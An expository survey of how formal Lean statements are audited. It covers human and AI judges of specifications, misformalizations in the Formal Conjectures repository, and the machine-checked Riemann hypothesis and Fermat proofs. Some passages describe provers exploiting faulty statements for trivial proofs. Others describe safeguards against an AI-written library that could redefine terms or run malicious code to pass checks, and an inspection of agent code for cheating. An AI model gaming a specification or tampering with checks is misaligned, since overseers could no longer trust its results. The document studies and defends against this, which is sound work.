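Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with English descriptions. Each function came with an LLM-written assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the output. The programmers judged whether the assertion was correct. They recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as random guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

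The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements common to two lists, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct output is [1]. The faulty assertion computed the answer from the first list without removing repeats, so its expected output was [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

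Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall, and programmers' experience did not predict their accuracy. Programmers were less accurate with a comment that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with an exact comment, and more confident than with no comment. Formal libraries may have the same problem, because nearly every definition has an English description and reviewers tend to read it first.

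In a follow-up, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an input on which it failed. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. A reviewer who tries examples only when suspicious will not try them on a wrong statement that looks fine. This is a good reason to ask for special cases from the start, as the AnnalsChallenge team did.

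Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found the same bias towards acceptance in a different task. They gave 62 people sets of rules, written in a logic for describing events over time, for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. A set of rules was valid if every plan that obeyed it won the game. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could obey them, or that some plan obeyed them and lost. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

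Participants did worst on rules that allowed a loss, perhaps because they imagined one winning plan and stopped there. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, although participants preferred it.

These error rates do not carry over to expert mathematicians, because the programmers spent about two minutes on each question, while the AnnalsChallenge reviewers had months and knew the subject. The direction of the mistakes is more likely to carry over. In both experiments, people were better at accepting correct specifications than at rejecting wrong ones, and their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right.

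### How well AI judges do

The AnnalsChallenge audits show that models can find errors that experts missed, but they don't measure how many errors the models miss. Several groups have measured this by comparing AI verdicts with expert labels or with errors the groups planted.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked AI systems to translate statements from university textbooks into Lean. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the translations, as did three human reviewers working independently. The combined AI verdict matched the human majority on 54 of 59 translations (91.5%) by Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76 to 91% of the translations.

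Most of Aristotle's translations were correct, which makes agreement easy, so this result is weak evidence that AI judges are as good as people. Of the translations that compiled, the human majority considered only six wrong, and the AI judges accepted two of those.

The reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply. One textbook statement is that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A Lean translation by another system did not require the matrices to be invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, while GPT-5.2 gave it 6 and Gemini 10.

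Zhang and colleagues also tried a stronger review, in which Claude Opus 5.5 could run Lean to test for suspected errors and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. They ran it on 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and people had labelled. The review found 47 of the 57 errors that the human majority had confirmed. It also flagged four of the 12 translations that the majority considered faithful, and checks in Lean confirmed that two of the four were wrong. One was false because it lacked the hypothesis a ≤ b. Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard for scoring AI judges.

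AI judges did far worse on longer formalizations. In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize theorems at postgraduate to research level, including any supporting definitions. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, voted three times each on whether the results were faithful, and two experts judged the same results. The panel of models agreed with the experts 78.5% of the time, but only about 18% of the results were faithful, so rejecting everything would have scored 82%. The panel rejected nearly everything, including 91% of the faithful results. Length may be part of the reason for its poor performance, since the reference solutions average 4.5 supporting declarations each.

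A different check worked much better. For each theorem, Han and colleagues prepared a set of smaller theorems that are together equivalent to the intended statement. Lean then checked whether the submitted statement implied each of them, and whether together they implied the submitted statement. This check agreed with the experts 98.8% of the time and accepted nothing they considered wrong. Ideally, Mathlib's test lemmas would work the same way. However, someone has to write a correct formal statement first to know which smaller theorems to use, and even here the team had to withdraw one problem because its reference statement was wrong.

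In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) planted errors in formal statements of competition problems, for example by changing a number or negating the conclusion. They also reworded some statements without changing the meaning, so that a judge could not score well just by noticing edits. Their method uses one model to translate the formal statement back into English without seeing the original problem, and another to compare the translation with the original. When the translator could see the original, the share of errors caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because the translator drew on the original problem instead of the formal statement.

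The table compares the judges on two measures. Some of the percentages follow from averages, precision and recall that the researchers published.

| Study | Judge | Material | Faithful items accepted | Faulty items caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | Python assertions | 74% | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Aristotle's translations that compiled | 44 of 47 | 4 of 6 |
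| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, then GPT-6.1 Sol | Translations GPT-5.2 had rejected | 8 of 12 | 47 of 57 |
| Han and colleagues | Nine votes from three models | Research-level formalizations | 9% | 93% |
| Amster and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown both texts and a checklist | Lean statements with planted errors | 70% | 96% |
| Amster and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown a blind translation | Lean statements with planted errors | 87% | 88% |

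The rows do not rank the judges, because the materials differ so much. Only the last two rows use the same statements, and on these the blind translation has the better average but misses three times as many errors as the checklist. An auditor with enough people to look at every finding might therefore prefer the checklist. Judges also differ a lot. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 94.6% on the same Lean statements with neither a checklist nor a blind translation. But planted errors in single statements are easier to find than a subtle error several definitions down, and Amster and colleagues did not test long developments.

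As a library improves, false alarms make up a larger share of a judge's rejections. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that misses 10% of faulty statements and wrongly rejects 10% of faithful ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors falls from 79% when 30% of the statements are faulty to 8% when 1% are. They saw this effect when GPT-5.2 judged translations by the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 translations, and the stronger review classified only 4 of those as translation errors.

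People could decide on every finding for AnnalsChallenge because there were only 50 files. In a library of 10,000 statements, 100 of them faulty, the same hypothetical judge would flag 1,080 statements for people to examine. Of those, 90 would have real errors, and the judge would miss the other 10 faulty statements.

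## Formal Conjectures, where no proof exists to test the statement

AnnalsChallenge could compare any easy proof or disproof of a Lean statement with the theorem's published proof. An open problem has no published proof to compare with. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true or how long its proof should be, and everyone expects attempts to fail.

When a theorem already has a known proof, failed attempts to prove its formal version can indicate that the formal statement is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false target statements that passed several rounds of an AI agent's own review. One used a rectangle's area as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve goes up and down. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples.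 *AI4SLT* therefore recommends rechecking a statement when its `sorry` persists. This is good advice for known theorems, but it doesn't help identify faulty statements of open conjectures, because all of them have a persistent `sorry`.

Google DeepMind opened its Formal Conjectures repository to the public in May 2025. The paper *Formal Conjectures* reports that the repository contains 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved research problems. Almost half of the statements come from problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects more than 1,200 of Erdős's problems on erdosproblems.com.

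A correct statement of an open problem is useful because it exists before the proof does, so whoever finds the proof cannot adjust the statement to suit it. In 2026, Lean proofs of statements already in the repository confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem. The reliability of that confirmation depends on how well the statements were reviewed.

### Review before merging

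People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Before the launch, outside experts including Buzzard, Commelin and Nash audited the general setup and the first set of problems. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most now use AI coding agents or autoformalization systems. Reviewers use language models to compare the Lean code with its source, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, runs on submissions before anyone merges them. The repository's linters check subject tags and documentation, so they don't catch errors in meaning.

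Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, which creates another way to cheat, even by accident. The README of *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of asking which natural numbers have some property P. A solver could answer "the set of natural numbers with property P" and prove it correct. Lean would accept the proof, so a person has to judge whether the answer is meaningful.

Leaving a blank for the answer can change the question. Suppose the problem is to calculate 1/2 × 2. Lean may not fix the type of these numbers until the solver fills in the answer. The equation is then true if the solver enters the rational number 1, but also if the solver enters the natural number 0, because natural-number division rounds 1/2 down to 0. The repository now declares the answer separately, with its type, so the solver cannot change which arithmetic applies.

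### Testing a definition

Contributors who introduce a definition are supposed to prove test lemmas about it. One definition in the repository is natural density, which measures how large a share of the natural numbers a set A contains:

d(A) = lim |A ∩ {1, …, n}| / n as n → ∞

The repository has lemmas on basic properties of density, including that the even numbers have density 1/2 and that a set's density is at most that of any set containing it. The lemma about even numbers would catch many mistakes. For example, if someone counted a set's members up to 2n but still divided by n, the even numbers would have density 1.

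Both lemmas would still hold if a contributor mistakenly wrote the formula for lower or upper density instead of natural density, because the ratio in the formula has a limit for the even numbers. The ratio has no limit for some other sets, such as the numbers whose first digit is 1. These make up 1/9 of the numbers up to 999 and more than half of those up to 1,999, and the ratio keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. The set therefore has no natural density, but it has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9. A test lemma about this set would expose the mistake.

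The repository has 2,144 test statements and 608 that develop the basic theory of a definition, together 36.4% of the total. About 98% of each kind have proofs in the repository. Without a proof, a test lemma would only add another statement to audit.

Supporting statements, meaning tests, basic theory or textbook results, are unevenly spread. They make up 1,455 of the 1,800 statements from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), but only 654 of the 3,424 for Erdős problems. Integer sequences are easy to test because the encyclopedia lists their first terms. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate 492 OEIS conjectures into Lean. Their proving agent, AlphaProof Nexus, had to prove that each definition gave the right first few terms before it could try the conjecture.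 It then proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be new and correctly formalized.

Even a thorough set of tests for a definition says little about the conjecture that uses it. The contributor may define density perfectly and then leave out a hypothesis. *Formal Conjectures* sorts 291 repaired errors by cause:

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket put a whole equation inside a limit, instead of a ratio |
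| Lean's types and operations | 103 | "Odd coefficients" covered the zeros above a polynomial's degree |
| Mistranslation of the source | 140 | A problem asked for a graph on one fixed set of vertices, instead of on any set |
| Convention the source left unstated | 23 | A problem meant for large N included N = 1 |
| Mistake in how later texts reported the problem | 15 | "Exactly" replaced "at most" |
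| Mathematical mistake in the source | 1 | A problem lacked an upper bound |

Tests of definitions are most useful against errors in the second row. Mistranslations are more common, and catching them requires testing the whole statement. The example with N = 1 comes from a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. Let A and B be subsets of {1, …, N} that each have at least N^0.49 elements. Green asks whether the sum of some element of A and some element of B must be composite. If N = 1, then A and B can both be {1}, whose only sum is 2, which is prime. The Lean version therefore had a one-line disproof, which anyone trying the smallest case would have found. The repaired version requires N to be sufficiently large.

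The repository also puts solved cases next to open ones. For example, mathematicians conjecture that Hadamard matrices, a kind of square matrix with entries 1 and −1, exist in every size 4k. They know this for all k up to 166, so the first open case is k = 167. If a prover disproved one of the known cases, the definition would have to be wrong.

### Proof and disproof as a detector

AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove or disprove statements throughout the repository. According to *Formal Conjectures*, people who inspect the resulting proofs mostly find misformalizations. This method can find errors from any cause, including errors in the original source. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a late 2025 guest post on Buzzard's blog, Alexeev remarks that AlphaProof's counterexamples had often led people to change the problem. As a result, none of the Lean proofs then listed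 on erdosproblems.com came from AlphaProof.

Erdős Problem 918 shows how small an error in a formal statement can be. It concerns infinite graphs and their chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes, and ℵ₀ is the size of the natural numbers. Erdős and András Hajnal asked in 1968 whether a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ could have chromatic number *at most* ℵ₀ on every set of ℵ₁ vertices. A 1969 paper by Erdős omitted "at most", and an internal draft of the Lean statement required exactly ℵ₀.

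AlphaProof found that the draft had a trivial solution. If a set of ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number ℵ₀, we can colour it with countably many colours. Some colour must then have ℵ₁ vertices, because if every colour had only countably many, the whole set would be countable. No edges join vertices of the same colour, so those ℵ₁ vertices need only one colour, not the ℵ₀ that the draft requires. No graph can therefore satisfy the draft's condition. Changing "exactly" back to "at most" restores the problem.

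When a proof is suspiciously easy, a person still has to decide what is wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a more automatic test for questions with a single correct answer. Provers try to prove several candidate answers, and the test flags the statement if Lean accepts proofs for two of them. One possible cause is contradictory hypotheses, from which any answer follows.

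The researchers tried this on AI translations of competition problems. The provers proved at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two answers for 5.4%. Two judges agreed that 187 of the statements with two answers (83%) were unfaithful. They also agreed that 17 were faithful, but correctly changed their minds about all 17 after learning that Lean had accepted two answers, because a faithful version of a question with one answer can't have two. The test could not catch errors in statements for which the provers found no answers, and open research problems are much harder than competition problems.

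### Erdős problems with easy solutions

Problem 728 is the one case that *Formal Conjectures* attributes to a mathematical mistake in the source. As first stated in Lean, it asked whether for all positive numbers ε and C there are natural numbers a, b and n, with n positive, such that:

- a and b are both greater than εn
- a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!
- a + b > n + C log n

When n = 1, the size of C, which is supposed to make the problem difficult, has no effect because log 1 = 0. For any a greater than ε, setting b = a + 1 reduces the second condition to the requirement that a! · (a + 1)! divide (2a)!. This always holds because the quotient is a Catalan number, which is an integer. With a = 3 and b = 4, 3! · 4! = 144 divides 6! = 720, with quotient 5.

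The repaired version considers only sufficiently small ε. For every C′ > C, it also requires the upper bound a + b < n + C′ log n. When n = 1, a + b would have to be both greater than 1 and less than 1, so the easy solution no longer works.

AI also contributed to the problem's real solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026, based on an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's wording was still vague then, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. Aristotle produced another proof on 6 January from a further GPT-5.2 Pro response, and the paper describes the problem as fully resolved. This result is separate from the earlier, easy solution to the literal wording.

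In Problem 480, the fault was a single letter. Given an infinite sequence of numbers x₁, x₂, … between 0 and 1, the problem asks whether infinitely many pairs m and n satisfy this inequality:

|x₍ₘ₊ₙ₎ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n)

The formalizer wrote m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. If n = 0, the left side is |xₘ − xₘ| = 0, and the right side is also 0 because Lean defines division by zero as 0. Every nonzero m therefore gives a valid pair, so there are infinitely many pairs. Requiring n ≠ 0 fixes this. Aristotle exploited the error. The mathematician John Baez calls what it found a trivial proof and Alexeev calls it a counterexample, but both blame the formalization. Fan Chung and Ron Graham had already solved the intended problem.

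Problem 124 is harder to classify because Erdős had published the version that AI solved. The problem concerns whole numbers d of at least 3, called bases, for which the values of 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The easier version asks whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of a given base at most once and counting d⁰ = 1 as a power.

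Aristotle found a proof overnight in November 2025, after Alexeev had selected several open problems and gone to bed. One very short proof starts by listing all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, with repeats, so that 3, 4 and 7 give 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. For any power x on the list, the powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so each number on the list is at most one more than the sum of those before it. The sums then have no gaps, so every positive integer is a sum of numbers from the list.

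The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Graham and Winnie Li, excludes low powers such as 1 and requires the bases to have no common factor. Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts at 3, and the argument fails immediately. The condition on common factors is necessary because if all the bases were even, every sum would be even too. This version still appeared to be open when Alexeev wrote the post.

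The Lean statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis, but this error was harmless because Aristotle's proof did not use it. The proof's value depended on which of Erdős's two versions it had proved. In the Lean community thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the statement was right. Bloom then explained that the AI had solved the easier version. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder one and miswritten it, but noted that the 1996 paper had not mentioned the easy argument, so its four authors may have overlooked it.

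The difficulty in Problem 741(i) is the word "density". Let A + A be the set of all sums of two elements of A. The problem is whether, whenever A + A has positive density, A can be split into two parts A₁ and A₂ so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ also have positive density. Natural density requires a limit to exist, so a split can fail this condition even when both sets of sums contain a large share of the integers.

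Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in the repository. After the agent settled the natural-density version of 741(i), people changed "density" to "upper density", and the agent solved that version too. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the agent disproved the first version and proved the second, and that the lower-density version remains open. The outcomes differ even though the simple density tests could not tell the three definitions apart.

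Tsoukalas and colleagues reported nine solved statements. After each solution, experts on their team checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. The other results include two parts of a three-part problem and a variant of another problem. Such results can be useful, but anyone counting solved problems has to check which version each proof covers.

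### How many errors remain

On 2 October 2026, Browning and colleagues counted 511 merged fixes and 3,604 statements in the repository. The ratio, 14%, is not an error rate, because the fixes have accumulated since the repository began, while the 3,604 statements are those present on that day, including repaired ones. A statement can also need several fixes. For example, *Formal Conjectures* lists four pull requests that corrected the Lean version of Erdős Problem 128. A fix to a shared definition, in turn, can repair several statements. The count of fixes also excludes errors that nobody has found.

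The counts also depend on what is counted. The 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures* include test lemmas and multiple versions of the same problem, and it reports 511 fixes but 291 errors. It classifies the errors by cause but does not report how many provers, language models and people reading the code each found, so readers cannot tell from the total which kind of review works best.

The repository's maintainers did a more informative audit, on a random sample of 100 statements from a fixed early release. They checked the statements using later fixes, language models and their own reading, and found 14 that were unfaithful, which matches the 14% above by coincidence. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 9% to 22%, and 14 is a minimum because the audit may have missed some errors. Seven of the errors changed the meaning slightly but left a valid problem that was at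 least as hard. Four made the statement unprovable, and three made it weaker than intended.

The sample contained no open conjectures. Half of its statements were solved research problems, and 43 of the other 50 were tests or basic facts about definitions. The error rate for open conjectures could be higher, since a reviewer has no proof to compare them with.

AlphaProof also ran on the same sample of 100 statements, ten times at each of two search budgets. It disproved none, so it exposed none of the four unprovable statements that way. These runs used AlphaProof's search without the extra training it can do while working on a problem, and the easiest errors may already have been removed from the repository after earlier runs. Stronger provers may do better, but a prover's failure to settle an open conjecture is very weak evidence that the statement is right.

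## The Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem, where the statement is short and the proof is vast

Mathlib had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis by early 2025, when nobody could prove or disprove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of that statement, which Alpöge had found with Claude. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, and Alpöge told the Hindustan Times that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

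This took just a day because computers could check the proof, so people only had to judge whether one line of Lean means the Riemann hypothesis.

### Buzzard's four questions

The certificate answers four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier, for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a theorem:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
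4. Is the proof valid?

The second question can be hard to answer for a very large library. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The computer then ran out of memory. According to the Xena Project post, he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

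For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the library without errors, and all of them got the same export file, which lists every definition, statement and proof as plain data. Lean source files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file could interfere with a check. Checkers can read an export without running any of the author's code, so the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their proof checks on the export.

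Only the first question requires someone who knows the mathematics.

### Reading Mathlib's definition

The hypothesis is about the Riemann zeta function. When the real part of a complex number s is greater than 1, the function is given by a series:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

There is exactly one way to extend this function to all other complex numbers except 1 so that it stays differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Mathlib's version, a one-line definition named `RiemannHypothesis`. It has these clauses, in order:

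| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in this list, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

Two details could have gone wrong. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the third row needs n + 1 to make the list start at −2. Using n alone would also have excluded s = 0, which would have been harmless because ζ(0) is −1/2. In the last row, natural-number division would have rounded 1/2 down to 0, but Lean uses real division because `s.re` is a real number.

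Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* that Loeffler first announced a version without the clause about s = 1, and that Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed the gap. Nobody had chosen the conventional value that Mathlib's zeta function takes at 1. It followed from conventions used earlier in the construction, and if it had been 0, the version without the clause would have been false.

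Mathlib's construction has three steps. The first defines a function Λ₀ by an integral that is finite for every s. The others are:

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

ζ(s) = π^(s/2) · Λ(s) / Γ(s/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to complex numbers. At s = 1, the term 1/(1 − s) becomes 1/0, which Lean sets to 0. To find what is left, we can look at values of s close to 1. There the true zeta function is approximately 1/(s − 1) + γ, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The dropped term contributes approximately 1/(s − 1) + (γ + log 4π)/2 to that. Subtracting the second from the first gives Mathlib's value:

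ζ(1) = γ − (γ + log 4π)/2 = (γ − log 4π)/2 ≈ (0.577 − 2.531)/2 ≈ −0.98

Mathlib also has a machine-checked proof that this value is not zero, which Imperial College London's *Asymptotics of ζ s as s → 1* lists as `riemannZeta_one_ne_zero`. The hypothesis ζ(s) = 0 therefore already rules out s = 1, so the statements with and without the explicit exclusion of s = 1 are equivalent.

The clause excluding s = 1 still makes the statement easier to audit. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* includes theorems that `riemannZeta` equals the series when the real part of s is greater than 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result of complex analysis, any two functions with both properties agree everywhere except possibly at 1. A reader who trusts Mathlib's complex numbers, infinite sums and derivatives can therefore skip the three-step construction.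 Without the clause, the reader would also have to work out the value at 1. Loeffler and Stoll put the code supporting the construction at about 4,200 lines, some of which covers more general functions.

These theorems also protect against a more dangerous mistake at s = 0. The gamma function has no value at 0, and Mathlib gives it the value 0 there, so Mathlib sets ζ(0) to −1/2 separately. Otherwise, the last step of the construction would divide by 0 and make ζ(0) equal to 0. The formal Riemann hypothesis would then be false, because 0 is not one of the excluded points and its real part is not 1/2. But the function would also jump at 0, so Mathlib's contributors could not have proved it differentiable there.

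The Lean and Mathlib communities point out that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement carefully. Expert review alone does not show that the statement is correct, since 11 of the 50 AnnalsChallenge statements still contained formalization mistakes after it. The two theorems are stronger evidence, because they determine the function. Another possible check would be to prove the statement equivalent to a 2020 formalization by Gomes and Kontorovich, which states the hypothesis through the alternating series 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …. Loeffler and Stoll had not tried to do this.

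### Matching the proof to the statement

A library of 17 million lines could contain its own definition of `RiemannHypothesis`, or a copy of Mathlib with one line changed. For example, if the library defined `riemannZeta` as a function that always equals 1, the function would have no zeros, and the hypothesis would be vacuous and easy to prove, even though the theorem would look the same.

Comparator guards against this. The trusted file, called the challenge, states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof and, in this case, imports only Mathlib. The submission, or solution, must contain a theorem with the same name and a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works as follows:

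1. It compiles the challenge and the solution in a sandbox and exports both.
2. It checks that the two statements match, along with every definition they use directly or indirectly.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through nanoda.

The false zeta function would fail at the second step, even if its definition were many files down. The result is reliable only if the challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy, and if the user has not already compiled the solution, because malicious code in it could have altered the challenge file.

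Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published detailed results on the day of the announcement. Some came from con-leche, an independent proof checker that can also compare statements.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile the library | All 175,187 modules (Lean files) compiled without errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | All 8,322 were identical |
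| Check the whole export with nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Check the whole export with con-leche | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in just over 3 minutes |
| Compare the challenge and the solution with con-leche | All five statements matched; the challenge had 51,692 declarations |

Comparator had not finished its full run when Sutherland posted these results, but according to the communities' certificate, it later confirmed the match. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model had found the proof. This connection matters little, because Sutherland published the exports, their digital fingerprints and the commands, so anyone could repeat the checks with other tools.

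The challenge contains 51,692 declarations, about 3.5% as many as the proof. They include all the definitions the five statements depend on, from the zeta function down to the natural numbers, and the lemmas those definitions need. All except the five theorems come from Lean and Mathlib. Nobody read these declarations one by one in November.

One of the five theorems is the Riemann hypothesis, and another extends it to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. For the other four, a match shows that the library proves what the challenge file states, but someone still has to read that file to check whether it states the theorem correctly.

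### Checkers with a correctness proof

Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers. Independent checkers have become more important since researchers found faults in the kernel in 2026.

The number of checkers matters less than their quality. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests proof checkers, listed 36 programs and variants in late November, including some in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Several accepted at least one of the arena's 97 invalid proofs. Con-leche and con-ron accepted none, though each declined to judge three. Declining is the safe response when a proof uses a feature that the checker doesn't support. Older versions of both also declined the Riemann proof because it uses a kind of definition they didn't support, and con-leche's developers had to extend the program before it could accept the proof.

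Con-leche and con-ron also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The formal proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the examples tried. It also addresses the worry that the rules of Lean's logic might be contradictory. Additional kernels cannot address this, because every checker that faithfully implemented contradictory rules would accept the same false theorem.

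The correctness proof assumes that the axioms of set theory are consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary mathematics cannot prove its own consistency. The proof also doesn't cover the hardware, and a computer has to check the proof itself. Carneiro has proved only parts of the kernel correct in Lean4Lean, another independent checker, though even that work uncovered a soundness bug. Lean4Lean also accepted all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof, five of them only after Sutherland raised its limit on computation steps.

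### Short proofs, long definitions

The length of the proof did not affect the work on the first question. An auditor would have read the same line of Lean if the proof had been 17 lines long. The effort needed to audit a theorem's meaning depends on its definition chain. The chain for the Riemann hypothesis is long, as the 51,692 declarations show, but the statement took little effort to audit because people already trusted every definition in the chain. If Alpöge had needed a new definition of the zeta function, someone would have had to read it or prove that it agreed with Mathlib's.

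A one-line theorem statement can still take a lot of work to audit. The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture is one example. Another is the classification of finite simple groups, which depends on thousands of lines of definitions that people have not vetted.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic had asked Buzzard to examine came out in September 2026. It translated a later version of the first correct proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500.

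People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. They occasionally encouraged the agents or suggested priorities, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that they contributed no other mathematics. The agents wrote all the other statements and checked one another's.

They worked on a platform named Prove2Me, which divides a project into cards. Each card has one theorem statement and, eventually, its proof. The platform checks a card's proof assuming that the statements on the cards below it are true, so many agents can work at once. But if two cards relied on each other, both could pass although neither had been proved. After the last card closed, an agent therefore told colleagues not to call the theorem formalized until a separate check had finished.

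The team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform and then built them as one Lean project. The build also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. Comparator confirmed the match with a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and nanoda accepted every declaration.

Buzzard also checked the code for cheating, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. An AI agent searched for every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and Buzzard inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, which only set up a shorthand for writing proofs. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely and that the code plainly developed the mathematics the proof needs.

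### Why a wrong intermediate definition does no harm to the theorem

The proof assumes that some a, b and c satisfy aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p and uses them to construct an elliptic curve, a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation. It then shows that the curve is modular, a property that links it to highly symmetric functions called modular forms, and derives the existence of a modular form that cannot exist. The agents had to define dozens of concepts for this argument, but the statement of the final theorem involves only natural numbers and powers.

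A smaller example shows why errors in those definitions can't make the final theorem wrong. Suppose we want to prove that 8 is not prime, and we mistakenly define "even" as "a multiple of 4". We prove that 8 is even in this sense and that no such number is prime. Both lemmas are true, and so is the conclusion, because we could replace "even" with "a multiple of 4" throughout the proof. But someone who reuses our definition in another project could prove that 6 is not even.

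Similarly, if the agents had defined "modular" too narrowly, they might have been unable to prove that the curve is modular. If they had defined it too broadly, they might have been unable to derive the impossible modular form. Lean accepted both steps with the same definition, so it was good enough for this proof, whether or not it matches what number theorists mean by the word.

### What the agents found in one another's statements

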